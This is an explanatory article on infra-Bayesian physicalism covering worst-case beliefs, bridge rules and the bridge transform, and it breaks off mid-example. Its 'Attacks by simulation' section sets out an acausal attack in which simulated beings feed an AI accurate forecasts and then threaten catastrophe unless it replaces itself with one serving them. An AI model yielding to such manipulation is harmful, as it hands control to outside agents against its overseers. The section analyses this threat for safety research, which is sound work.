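# Infra-Bayesian physicalism: agents that hold beliefs about which computations the universe runs

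## What is an infra-Bayesian agent, and what does it mean to hold beliefs about computations?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of how an agent could reason and choose while being part of the world it reasons about. Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory), and Alexander Appel published it in November 2021. Marcus Ogren and Kosoy revised it in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025). Such an agent holds beliefs about the physical world and about the outputs of computer programs, and uses both to work out which programs the world is running, including its own.

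Infra-Bayesian physicalism extends infra-Bayesianism, an earlier theory by Kosoy and Appel. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* in nLab, a collaborative mathematics wiki, defines it as a theory of reinforcement learning for cases where the truth may not be among the possibilities the learner considers. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards or losses.

Most theory in that field starts from a Cartesian agent, which is separate from its environment and interacts with it only by sending actions and receiving observations. The classical example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives more weight to those that a short program can generate. As observations come in, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them, and it picks the actions with the highest expected reward.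 Each hypothesis has to predict what the agent will see, so a theory of physics can serve as a hypothesis only together with a bridge rule, the extra information that translates physics into the agent's observations and actions.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

AIXI performs well if the true environment is computable, because then one hypothesis in its prior (its starting weights over hypotheses) is exactly right. But no program can carry out AIXI's own calculation, so a world that contains AIXI is not among its hypotheses. A smaller agent that a real computer could run has the same problem. It must work with many hypotheses, so each has to take less computation than the whole agent, while a complete model of a world containing the agent would take more. Kosoy gave this argument as one case of a wider problem in an interview with Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP. As another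 reason, she said that an agent that hears a prediction of its own next action may do the opposite, which resembles the paradoxes of self-reference in logic.

Learning theorists call a problem realizable if one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true, and non-realizable if none is. In the realizable case, a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that a Bayesian's predictions converge on the truth, at least for the course of action the Bayesian actually follows. There is no general guarantee in the non-realizable case. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory article on the motivation for infra-Bayesianism, gives an example with a coin. A learner assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has some fixed bias, with all biases equally likely. After N flips with h heads, the learner's probability for heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(N +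 2). Suppose the actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 31 flips, 21 of them heads, the learner gives heads a probability of 22/33, or two thirds, but the next 32 flips are all tails. The learner then expects tails, but the next 64 flips are all heads, and the predictions keep swinging this way without ever converging.

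A learner's errors about one part of the world can also spread to the part it has right. In *14*, a later episode of the same podcast (Filan, 2022), Kosoy gives the example of a stream of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern and the odd-numbered bits do something that no hypothesis in the prior captures. An ordinary hypothesis predicts both kinds of bit together, so one that is right about the even bits but badly wrong about the odd bits can lose out to one that is mediocre on both. The learner then ends up with wrong beliefs about the even bits as well.

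It is debatable how much of this follows from the agent being smaller than its world. Vinayak Pathak, who has published on learning theory, doubted that an agent must be able to simulate a process in order to learn about it. His counterexample uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. An unknown function assigns a number to every graph, and the learner has two hypotheses about that number. The first is that it is the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, and the second is that it is the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. No known efficient method computes either quantity for graphs in general, so an efficient learner cannot simulate either hypothesis. It can still tell them apart by asking for the number assigned to a single graph, one with n points that are all joined to one another. The number is n under the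 first hypothesis and 1 under the second. Pathak concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the whole class of hypotheses, rather than on that of any single hypothesis.

A respondent told him, on the page of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, that this is true but "mostly immaterial". The respondent argued that, outside contrived examples, a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn rarely contains any that are infeasible to evaluate. It is also very implausible that anyone could write down a class that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the real universe.

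This seems a reasonable defence of the conclusion, though it gives up part of the original argument. Pathak's example shows that "cannot learn" does not follow from "cannot simulate", so the defence relies instead on an unproven judgement about which hypothesis classes people could build in practice. However, his learner identifies the true function but still cannot compute its value on a hard graph, which would matter to an agent that has to act on its predictions. His example is also realizable by construction, since one of the two hypotheses is true, so it doesn't address the case where the truth is not among the hypotheses.

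### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism handles cases where none of an agent's hypotheses fully describes the world by allowing hypotheses that leave parts of it unspecified. Kosoy told Filan that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because every hypothesis they can handle is a fully specified probability distribution of limited complexity. A hypothesis that is a set of distributions doesn't have to make that assumption. For example, the hypothesis "every even bit is zero" is the set of all distributions under which the even bits are zero, whatever the odd bits are. This set is easy to describe even if no computer could compute the odd bits.

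Uncertainty of this form, expressed by a set of possible probabilities with no weights over the set, is called Knightian uncertainty. Economists and decision theorists had long worked with such sets under the name of imprecise probability. Kosoy credits their work and says that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already found a rule equivalent to the one for updating infra-Bayesian beliefs on evidence. She and Appel contributed a different mathematical formulation of that rule and the connection to reinforcement learning.

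An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions and chooses its policy by the worst case. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do after every possible course of events. For each policy, the agent finds the highest expected loss under any distribution in the set. It then adopts the policy for which this highest expected loss is lowest.

An infra-Bayesian agent must choose between two bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. Bet A loses 1 if the coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. Bet B loses 0.6 either way. The expected loss of A equals the chance of heads, so it could be as high as 0.7. The agent chooses B because its worst-case expected loss is lower, at 0.6.

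A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the same interval would put the chance of heads at 0.55 and take A. Filan asked Kosoy what an agent would lose by averaging in this way, and she answered that any average is again a single distribution, with guarantees only for worlds that match it. An agent that keeps the whole set has an expected loss no greater than the worst case it computed, as long as the true world lies somewhere in the set. This is only an upper bound, so the infra-Bayesian can still do worse than the Bayesian. If the true chance of heads is 0.7, the Bayesian loses 0.7 a flip on average and the infra-Bayesian loses 0.6, but the Bayesian loses less if the true chance is 0.45.

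The bound is more useful when something in the environment responds to the agent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a game against Omega, a very capable predictor. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is yes with probability one half. Omega asks one of them, and the player can decline or bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet has no influence on the truth, so he expects to gain five cents a round and bets. But Omega predicts how Bob would answer each question and, whenever he would get at least one wrong, asks one of those. Bob is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. He could avoid this by giving up his assumption about influence, but he would then have to hold some odd beliefs about cause and effect. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian,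 has a set that includes every way Omega's choice of question might depend on the answers. In the worst case, any bet she could make loses money on average, and declining costs nothing, so she declines. If Omega were picking questions at random, declining would cost her an average of five cents a round.

An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, but each hypothesis is a set. The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages the results using the prior. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the coin hypothesis above and to a second one, in which the chance of heads is between 0.1 and 0.2. The overall expected loss for bet A is half of 0.7 plus half of 0.2, which is 0.45. Bet B's is still 0.6, so the agent now prefers A.

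### Contributions and ultracontributions

Physicalism uses a slightly more general object than a set of probability distributions. A contribution assigns a non-negative number to each possible outcome, like a probability distribution, except that the total may be less than one. For the coin, 0.4 on heads and 0.6 on tails is a contribution, and so is 0.3 on heads and 0.5 on tails, which leaves 0.2 unassigned. An ultracontribution is a set of contributions that meets four conditions:

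- It is non-empty.
- It is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, so that the worst case is always a member of the set.
- It is convex: any mixture of two members is also a member.
- It is downward closed: if a contribution is in the set, so is every contribution that is nowhere larger.

The coin hypothesis becomes the set of all pairs (h, t), for heads and tails, with h at most 0.7, t at most 0.6 and h + t at most 1. The expected loss of a bet is the maximum, over the set, of h times the loss on heads plus t times the loss on tails. In symbols, for an ultracontribution Θ and a loss function L,

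Θ(L) = max over θ in Θ of Σₓ θ(x) L(x).

For bet A this is the largest possible h, which is 0.7. For bet B it is 0.6 times the largest possible total, which comes to 0.6. The answers are the same as before, because the added contributions are just the original ones with mass removed, and removing mass cannot raise an expected loss when no loss is negative.

The extra members are needed when the agent asks what would follow if some outcome did not occur. Kosoy told Filan that the agent keeps only the contributions that put zero on the excluded outcome. If the coin's set held only ordinary distributions, excluding heads would leave nothing, because every one of them gives heads at least 0.4. In the downward-closed set, excluding heads leaves the contributions with h = 0 and t up to 0.6. The gap between 0.6 and 1 measures how much the supposition conflicts with the original belief.

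Kosoy and Appel's earlier work uses utilities, so the agent maximises the minimum utility. Infra-Bayesian physicalism uses losses instead, so the worst case is the maximum loss. Kosoy describes the switch as just a convenient change of notation, and it is why the prefix "ultra" replaces "infra".

### Computational universes and physical states

Physicalism takes the machinery described so far, which could also describe beliefs about coins or weather, and applies it to what programs output. If a program r outputs either 0 or 1, there are two computational universes: y₀, in which r outputs 0, and y₁, in which it outputs 1. The set of computational universes is Γ. With three such programs, Γ would have eight members, one for each way of assigning outputs to all three, and only one member would be right about every program.

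The other ingredient is a set Φ of physical states. Each state is a complete description of the physical world, and Kosoy suggests thinking of it as timeless, covering the whole history at once. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one may describe the world in terms of quantum fields and another in terms of cells on a grid. In the toy case, the world consists of a screen that shows either 0 or 1, so Φ has two states.

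A physicalist hypothesis, Θ, is a joint belief about the outputs of computations and the state of the physical world. Formally, it is an ultracontribution on pairs (y, x), with y from Γ and x from Φ, that contains at least one contribution whose total mass is exactly one. The toy case has four pairs. If the screen belongs to a working computer that runs r and displays the result, the matching hypothesis consists of all contributions that put mass only on the pairs "r outputs 0, screen shows 0" and "r outputs 1, screen shows 1". It leaves complete Knightian uncertainty about which of the two pairs is real. If the screen has nothing to do with r, the hypothesis allows mass on all four pairs.

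Both hypotheses give the same beliefs about r alone and the same beliefs about the screen alone. Under either one, a bet that loses 1 if r outputs 1 has a worst-case loss of 1, and so does a bet that loses 1 if the screen shows 1. The hypotheses differ on a bet that loses 1 if the screen doesn't match r's output, which has a worst-case loss of 0 under the first and 1 under the second. An agent that is sure of the first hypothesis and sees a 1 on the screen can conclude that r outputs 1, whereas under the second it would learn nothing about r.

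Kosoy calls a link of this kind entanglement (the word has no quantum meaning here). The theory's central operation, the bridge transform, uses these links to determine which programs the physical world runs. The agent's prior covers hypotheses with all sorts of links and with none, and the agent has to learn from experience which ones to favour. Kosoy wants the prior to favour simple hypotheses, but the 2021 article did not define one explicitly, and she pointed Filan to an older construction of hers as a model.

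Γ allows for mathematically impossible outputs because an agent with limited computing power cannot run every program. The output of r is fixed, but until the agent has run r or found a shortcut, it is in the position of a person asked for the millionth digit of pi. Philosophers and computer scientists call this logical uncertainty. Leaving only the true computational universe in Γ would amount to assuming that the agent had already done all the mathematics. In Kosoy's view, infra-Bayesianism already handles logical uncertainty to some extent, and does so better once the agent has a computer on which to try programs out. She presents physicalism as a way to apply the resulting notion to the agent's place in the world, not as an advance on logical uncertainty itself.

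Some programs never halt, and no general method can identify them all. Every computational universe nevertheless assigns an output to every program. Kosoy and Appel first worried about this but then decided that it did no harm. The agent can never get evidence about the supposed output of a program that never halts, so it stays uncertain about something that makes no difference to what it observes.

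The agent also needs false outputs to make decisions. Its own source code is a program that takes the actions and observations so far as input and returns the next action. On any given input the program returns only one action, so every computational universe in which it returns a different one is false. To compare raising its left hand with raising its right, the agent has to consider both outputs, which it couldn't do if Γ contained only the true computational universe.

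## What goes wrong when an agent treats itself as separate from the world?

A Cartesian agent can do badly even when one of its hypotheses is exactly true. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but never supposes that the game is running the player. Kosoy and Appel (2021) describe problems that arise when an agent that sees itself this way has to learn about the world it is part of.

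### The cost of a bridge rule

Modern physics gives no observer a special place, so its laws do not specify where an agent is or what it sees. A Cartesian hypothesis has to add this in its bridge rule, which might have to translate a quantum wavefunction into a camera's pixel values, and the agent's actions into signals to a robot arm. Kosoy told Filan that this translation is "something monstrous", even though the laws themselves may be simple and elegant.

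The length of the bridge rule matters because AIXI uses the Solomonoff prior, which gives a hypothesis that takes n bits to write down a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. An agent with this prior also has no initial reason to expect to be a robot rather than a clump of dust in outer space, because a rule for reading observations off the dust is about as long as one for reading them off the robot's computer.

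The standard reply is that this penalty applies only once. Suppose that every hypothesis makes definite predictions, one bit at a time, and that the true one takes 1,000 bits to write down. The agent predicts each bit by a weighted majority vote of the hypotheses not yet ruled out. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, while the true hypothesis keeps its weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the agent can make at most 1,000 mistakes. That is very few compared with the number of bits an agent receives from a camera.

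Kosoy and Appel answer that practical algorithms can learn much more slowly than this, especially if they have to act as well as predict. In their example, an agent must enter an n-digit binary password. It gets a reward if the password is right and can try again if it is wrong. Each wrong guess rules out only one of the 2ⁿ possible passwords, so the time needed to find the right one grows as 2ⁿ, even though the password adds just n bits to the true hypothesis. A ten-digit password takes about 500 guesses on average, and a thirty-digit one takes about 500 million.

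The game shows that learning time can grow exponentially with the length of a hypothesis, but it doesn't show that this happens for bridge rules. The agent gets no feedback on a password until every digit is right, whereas every camera frame gives it some evidence about its position.

Kosoy and Appel's point about rare but serious errors seems stronger. Once the agent has ruled out the obviously wrong hypotheses, the rest agree about almost everything, so evidence that separates them may arrive slowly. A limit of 1,000 mistakes doesn't determine when they happen, and one may do serious harm if it leads to an action the agent can't undo. A cautious agent could refuse to act until all hypotheses above some minimum weight agree. But if a dangerous false hypothesis is 500 bits shorter than the true one, it starts with 2⁵⁰⁰ times the weight, and the agent would need an extremely low minimum to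 keep considering the true one.

A physicalist hypothesis needs no bridge rule. The agent knows its own source code, works out which inputs the world runs it on, and expects to see those inputs. Its losses must not depend on a translation from physics either, or it would need a bridge rule for them. This is one reason Kosoy and Appel define losses over computations. They expect such an agent to learn faster, but they have not proved it.

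### A towel over the camera

In Kosoy's next example, someone covers an AI's camera with a towel, so every pixel goes black. The AI might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and that the fine-structure constant (which sets the strength of electromagnetism) then changes. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis immediately, but for a Cartesian agent it is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics, because "all pixels are black" is a very short description of an observation.

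If the exception takes 20 bits to write, the hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. It keeps that relative weight until the camera first goes black, because both hypotheses make the same predictions until then. Other exceptions are equally short, and Kosoy and Appel conclude that AIXI-like agents would be highly uncertain about what follows any event that is simple from their own point of view. An uneventful first black frame would refute every exception that predicts a visible change at that frame, but an exception for the second black frame is only a few bits longer.

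In a physicalist hypothesis, the same exception would make the hypothesis much longer. Physics has no short expression for "this camera", so the hypothesis would have to single out one object among all the matter in the universe. Kosoy and Appel estimate that the exception would add about the length of the agent's own source code, because it has to apply exactly where the world runs that code on black images. On this estimate, the protection grows with the length of the agent's program and is weak when the program is very short.

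### Existence as evidence

People count the theory of evolution as more credible because it explains why they exist, and they then use it for other purposes, such as predicting that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence as given, so it has no need to explain it. Kosoy told Filan that such agents are "ontologically incapable" of reasoning about their origins, but this seems too strong. A hypothesis made of physics and a bridge rule can include a long past in which bacteria evolved, and the agent could find support for it in fossils or in a laboratory. However, the agent can't directly treat its own existence as further support.

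A physicalist hypothesis may imply that the world runs the agent's program with high probability, with low probability or not at all, and this affects how much the hypothesis counts when the agent chooses a policy. Suppose hypothesis A has a prior weight of 0.4 and gives the agent a 90% chance of existing, while hypothesis B has a weight of 0.6 and gives it a 10% chance. The agent can prepare for A or for B. It loses nothing if it exists and prepared for the right hypothesis, and it loses 1 otherwise. The expected loss is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.64 if it prepares for A and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94 if it prepares for B. The agent therefore prepares for A, although B has the higher prior weight. A Cartesian agent with the same weights would assume that it exists under both hypotheses and prepare for B.

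Hypotheses that predict too many versions of the agent also tend to lose influence. If the world runs the agent on every possible input, everything happens whatever the agent does, so its choice of policy makes little difference to its loss. Kosoy and Appel mention exceptions, such as a loss that depends only on the agent's actions, not its observations, but consider them contrived.

### Attacks by simulation

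An outsider can reason about why an agent exists even if the agent can't. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that a predictor using the Solomonoff prior can't take into account that someone is feeding data to a predictor with that prior, while intelligent beings elsewhere could. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that such beings could exploit this difference, and Mark Xu developed his argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Kosoy and Appel trace the danger to bridge rules.

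*Summary of the acausal attack issue for AIXI*, Appel's follow-up to the 2021 article, describes the attack step by step. Some short programs generate whole universes, and some of those universes contain intelligent agents who may want to influence ours. These agents choose two easily described places in their own universe, one to read data from and one to write to. They use the second to write accurate forecasts of what an AI in our universe will observe. The program "run that universe and read out the second place" is one of the AI's hypotheses, and it fits the data. The attack is called acausal because no signal passes between the universes. The attackers' universe may even be purely hypothetical, since AIXI considers every program and so takes this one's output into account.

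The attackers choose when to stop forecasting accurately. In Kosoy's version, they then predict that something horrible will happen unless the AI replaces itself with one that serves them. By the time the prediction proves false, the AI has already replaced itself. Filan added that if the threat covers every deviation from the attackers' instructions, an AI that always obeys will never learn that the threat was empty. Kosoy thinks an AI that only makes forecasts would also be at risk, because the attackers could choose forecasts with irreversible consequences in our world.

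The attack depends on which description is shorter. If K(X) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes X, the attackers need

K(their universe) + K(their two places) < K(our universe) + K(the AI's bridge rule).

The attackers also have to work out the AI's bridge rule, but this adds nothing to the left-hand side, because they do it while their universe runs, and a very short program can produce a very long and intricate computation. In Kosoy's example, the saving is 100 bits, which would make the AI consider the simulation 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely as the truth.

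One reader of Appel's *Summary* doubted that bridge rules have to be complicated. In a universe that runs on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, the bridge rule could be to output the values of the cell at (0, 0). That rule is short, but it gives the observations of an agent at that cell, and a real AI's camera is unlikely to be anywhere so easy to describe. The attackers benefit from this difference because they can choose to write somewhere that is easy to describe.

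Another reader objected that there are "too many pigeons and not enough holes", because the few simple universes would have to target a vastly larger number of complex ones. A respondent suggested that the attackers needn't pick a target in advance. They could infer from the incoming data which universe it came from and answer accordingly, perhaps for every universe that a computer could simulate in a reasonable time. This answers much of the objection, since one simple universe could then attack many complex ones. But it doesn't establish that the inequality holds for our universe, and Appel doesn't estimate either side. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives the argument some credence because the Solomonoff prior makes no allowance for the predictor itself running on a computer, but still expresses many reservations.

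Physicalism removes the bridge rule from the right-hand side of the inequality, so Kosoy and Appel don't expect the malign hypothesis to be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one, though they still consider attacks possible. An agent could then defend itself by acting only when all its reasonably likely hypotheses agree. A critic objected that this defense fails if the malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the probability. The true hypothesis therefore has to be within about 30 bits of them, and the critic doubted that removing bridge rules would be enough. Kosoy replied that only the laws of physics would then be left to explain, and asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about them that the true one could not. She suspects that physicalist agents in the same universe must come to agree, which would stop an AI from believing in a simulation when its user has no reason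 to, but she has no proof.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* also gives a reason to doubt that the problem is mainly about bridge rules. It argues that Christiano's conclusion follows from a more general argument that depends little on the Solomonoff prior. If that is right, agents with many different priors could have good grounds to suspect that they are in a simulation, and a better prior would remove only part of the threat.

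### Could AIXI become a physicalist by itself?

Wyeth and Hutter look for less drastic repairs and leave infra-Bayesian physicalism outside the scope of their paper. Their "joint AIXI" predicts its own actions as well as its observations. They prove that in an environment that only returns the bit the agent has just chosen, there are some sequences of actions for which the predictor never becomes reliably confident of this rule. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence. With a standard rescaling of its probabilities, the predictor does learn any deterministic environment.

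They are more hopeful about reflective AIXI, an earlier variant whose hypotheses can include worlds that contain the agent. It would handle an environment that contains a second copy of the agent, which is the case that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) raises against AIXI. But both variants use hypotheses about sequences of actions and observations, so a theory of physics would still need a bridge rule.

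AIXI might not need repairing if it could learn physicalism from experience. A selfish physicalist agent, whose losses depend only on its own experiences, behaves like a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior. AIXI's Solomonoff prior is universal, so it gives every sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any given computable prior would give it. The fraction is roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program for the other prior. So AIXI's prior already seems to include physicalism, with its weight reduced by a fixed factor.

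Kosoy and Appel reply that the program would have to be too long. A program for the physicalist prior has to check where the world runs the agent's source code, so it must contain that code. AIXI is uncomputable and has no finite source code, so no finite program could do this for AIXI.

A computable agent has finite code, but that code must be long if the agent is highly intelligent by Kosoy and Appel's measure. The measure is based on how rarely a randomly drawn policy does at least as well as the agent's own, with simpler policies more likely to be drawn. If the shortest program for the agent's policy has K bits, the probability of drawing that policy is at least about 2⁻ᴷ, so an agent with a short program can't score very high. A highly intelligent Cartesian agent therefore gives physicalism a small prior weight and needs a lot of data to learn it.

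The same obstacle arises when stating a Cartesian hypothesis in physicalist terms. The hypothesis has to describe a world that responds to the outputs of the agent's program, which again requires including the source code. An intelligent physicalist agent therefore gives little weight to the idea that it is separate from the world. Kosoy and Appel suggest that measuring the length of hypotheses relative to the agent's own code, so that the code adds no length, might make the two views roughly equivalent for selfish agents.

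Kosoy later told Filan that a Cartesian agent with access to a computer might discover physicalism if the computer could run a short version of the agent's program. In her toy example, the computer has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will halt, and AIXI becomes a short program on that computer. Discovering physicalism this way would reduce some of the problems, though she thinks an agent would still benefit from starting as a physicalist. She argues that even if starting that way made no practical difference, researchers would need the theory to analyse such a Cartesian agent, because it would end up with a very different hypothesis from the one they would naively expect.

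## How does the bridge transform work out which computations the universe runs?

A physicalist hypothesis links the outputs of programs to states of the world, but it doesn't list the programs that the world runs. The bridge transform derives this information from the links. Kosoy explained the idea to Filan as a test of whether the universe runs a given program. The test compares what the physical world would look like if the program output 0 with what it would look like if the program output 1. If the two worlds look completely different, the universe runs the program. If they look the same, the universe doesn't run it, or at least nobody can be sure that it does. If they partly overlap, the universe runs the program with some probability.

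In the example of a screen that displays the output of a program r, supposing that r outputs 0 leaves only worlds in which the screen shows 0, and likewise for 1. The world therefore runs r. If the screen has no connection with r, the agent's expectations about the screen are the same whichever output it supposes.

An agent can use the same test to find itself in the world. In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers its own program with the red room as input. It supposes first that the program returns "lift the left hand", then "lift the right hand". If the physical world differs between the two cases, the world runs the agent's program on that input, which is what it means for the hypothesis to predict a red room.

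### Manifest facts

The bridge transform represents what physics encodes about computations as a set, α, of all the computational universes compatible with it. Kosoy and Appel call this set the manifest facts. The set gets smaller as physics encodes more. With three programs that each output 0 or 1, for example, Γ has eight members. If physics encodes only that the first program outputs 0, α consists of the four universes in which it does. If physics encodes all three outputs, α has one member, and if physics encodes nothing about them, α is the whole of Γ.

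A computation is realized if its output is the same in every member of α. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* illustrates this with the computation 7 × 9. If the output is 63 in every member, the computation is realized. If it is 16 in one member and 42 in another, the computation is not realized, and nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer. This would require that nobody ever enters 7 × 9 into a working calculator, works it out in their head, or arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. So a computation can be realized in many ways besides a program running on a computer.

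### The definition

A physicalist hypothesis Θ concerns pairs (y, x) of a computational universe and a physical state. Its bridge transform, Br(Θ), is an ultracontribution on triples (y, α, x). Kosoy and Appel define it by stating which contributions it contains. A contribution θ on triples belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. θ puts mass only on triples in which y is a member of α.
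2. For every map s from Γ to Γ, the contribution pr(χ(s∗θ)) belongs to Θ.

Condition 1 requires the outputs that programs have in y to be compatible with what physics encodes about them.

Condition 2 alters θ and checks the result against the original hypothesis. A map s assigns a computational universe to each computational universe, and it may assign the same one to several of them or leave some unchanged. The alteration has three steps:

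- s∗ moves the mass on each triple (y, α, x) to the triple (s(y), α, x). The manifest facts and the physical state stay as they were.
- χ deletes the mass on any triple whose new computational universe is not a member of α.
- pr drops α from the triples that are left and adds up the mass of those that now look the same. This leaves a contribution on pairs (y, x).

If physics encodes no more than α, then replacing the actual computational universe with any other member of α should give a combination that the hypothesis also allows. If the hypothesis doesn't allow it, physics must encode something that distinguishes the two universes, so α was too large. χ deletes replacements outside α because they don't count against θ.

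Kosoy and Appel offer this reading as an intuition, but they say most of the justification for the definition comes from its mathematical properties. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to a quantum-mechanical agent and environment, remarks that the use of every map s "doesn't feel fully principled". The members of Γ are assignments of outputs to programs, and an arbitrary map takes no account of this structure. The article mainly needs maps that carry any computational universe to any other, so its results might still hold if the definition changed.

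The number of maps also grows quickly with the number of programs. With one program that outputs 0 or 1, there are four maps, but with three such programs there are 8⁸, or about 17 million, so checking them one by one is practical only in the smallest cases.

### One program and one screen

With a single program r, a computational universe is an output of r, so Γ = {0, 1}. The physical state is the digit on the screen, so Φ = {0, 1} as well.

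Suppose first that the screen displays r's output. The hypothesis then allows mass only on the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), with the output written first and the screen second. If r were unrealized when it outputs 0 and the screen shows 0, α would be {0, 1}. We can check whether this is possible by putting all the mass on the triple (0, {0, 1}, 0) and applying the four maps. The table shows the results for this triple and for α = {0}.

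| Map s | Result if α = {0, 1} | Result if α = {0} |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves both outputs alone | (0, 0): allowed | (0, 0): allowed |
| Sends both outputs to 0 | (0, 0): allowed | (0, 0): allowed |
| Sends both outputs to 1 | (1, 0): not allowed | No mass left: allowed |
| Swaps the outputs | (1, 0): not allowed | No mass left: allowed |

The set {0, 1} fails because it would allow r to output 1 while the screen shows 0. Putting less mass on the triple doesn't help, since any nonzero amount would end up on a pair the hypothesis excludes. The set {0} passes because χ deletes whatever the last two maps move to output 1, and the contribution with no mass belongs to every ultracontribution. The same reasoning applies when r outputs 1. Br(Θ) therefore consists of the contributions that put mass only on (0, {0}, 0) and (1, {1}, 1). The program is certainly realized, even though the agent may have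 no idea what it outputs.

Now suppose that the screen has nothing to do with r and that the agent knows nothing about either. The hypothesis allows all four pairs, so the result (1, 0) is no longer a problem and α = {0, 1} passes. But α = {0} still passes when r outputs 0, and α = {1} passes when r outputs 1, so the transform leaves open whether the world runs r.

For hypotheses like these, which specify only which pairs are possible, the definition reduces to a simple rule. In a triple (y, α, x), α can be any set of computational universes that contains y and whose members are all possible together with x. When a hypothesis also includes probabilities, α must still satisfy this rule, but the definition may exclude some sets that do.

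The transform adds beliefs about manifest facts without changing the beliefs the agent started with. Dropping α from every member of Br(Θ) gives exactly Θ. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* proves this in two steps. First, any contribution in Θ can be extended to triples by setting α = {y}, and the extended contribution always belongs to Br(Θ). Second, the definition's condition must hold for the identity map, so dropping α from any member of Br(Θ) gives a member of Θ.

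### When the output only shifts the odds

A program's output may make a physical system more likely to be in some states than others without determining which one it is in. Suppose the screen shows 0 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3 if r outputs 0. If r outputs 1, the screen shows 0 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about r's output.

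Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which here is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. It also equals one minus the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each state. Here the overlap is 0.4 for a screen that shows 0 plus 0.3 for one that shows 1, or 0.7.

Kosoy and Appel prove that, for one program with two outputs, the highest probability that the program is unrealized equals this overlap. To see that 0.7 is possible, suppose that r outputs 0 and divide the mass as follows:

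- 0.4 on the triple (0, {0, 1}, 0)
- 0.3 on the triple (0, {0, 1}, 1)
- 0.3 on the triple (0, {0}, 0)

Dropping α gives a mass of 0.7 to the screen showing 0 and 0.3 to it showing 1, as the hypothesis requires when r outputs 0. If a map sends output 0 to output 1, χ deletes the mass with α = {0}, which leaves 0.4 and 0.3. The hypothesis allows up to 0.4 and 0.6 when r outputs 1, so this result is also allowed. The contribution therefore belongs to Br(Θ), and in it r is unrealized with probability 0.7.

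No contribution can put a total mass of more than 0.7 on α = {0, 1}. The mass with α = {0, 1} and a screen that shows 0 is at most 0.4, because the map that sends both outputs to 1 moves all of it to the pair (1, 0), where the hypothesis allows at most 0.4. The mass with α = {0, 1} and a screen that shows 1 is at most 0.3, because the map that sends both outputs to 0 moves it to (0, 1), where the hypothesis allows at most 0.3.

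A faulty display could produce exactly the probabilities above. With probability 0.7, it ignores r and picks a digit at random, choosing 0 four times out of seven. With probability 0.3, it shows r's output correctly. No such mechanism could produce these probabilities if it used r less than 30% of the time, but one could use r more often, for example by running r every time and then adding noise to the result. The probabilities don't distinguish between these mechanisms, so 0.3 is only a lower bound on the probability that the world runs r. Kosoy's remark to Filan that the overlap "determines the probability" of the program running is therefore a little too strong.

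As the two distributions become identical, this lower bound falls gradually to 0. Kosoy (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, proves more generally that the transform is continuous when Γ and Φ are finite, so a small change in the hypothesis changes the result only slightly. Continuity fails if there are infinitely many physical states. Suppose that a pointer rests at position 0 if r outputs 0 and at position 1/n if r outputs 1. For every n, the two positions are different and r is certainly realized. In the limit they coincide, and r may suddenly be unrealized. Kosoy and Appel think a weaker form of continuity still holds in such cases.

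### Why a single probability distribution is not enough

The bridge transform gives almost useless answers if the agent's belief is a single probability distribution. Suppose the physical world is a blank screen with only one possible state. The screen can't encode anything about the computation r, so we would expect the transform to allow that the universe might not run r. Suppose also that the agent is a Bayesian who gives each of r's two outputs a probability of 0.5. Its belief, written as an ultracontribution, is the set of contributions that put at most 0.5 on each output.

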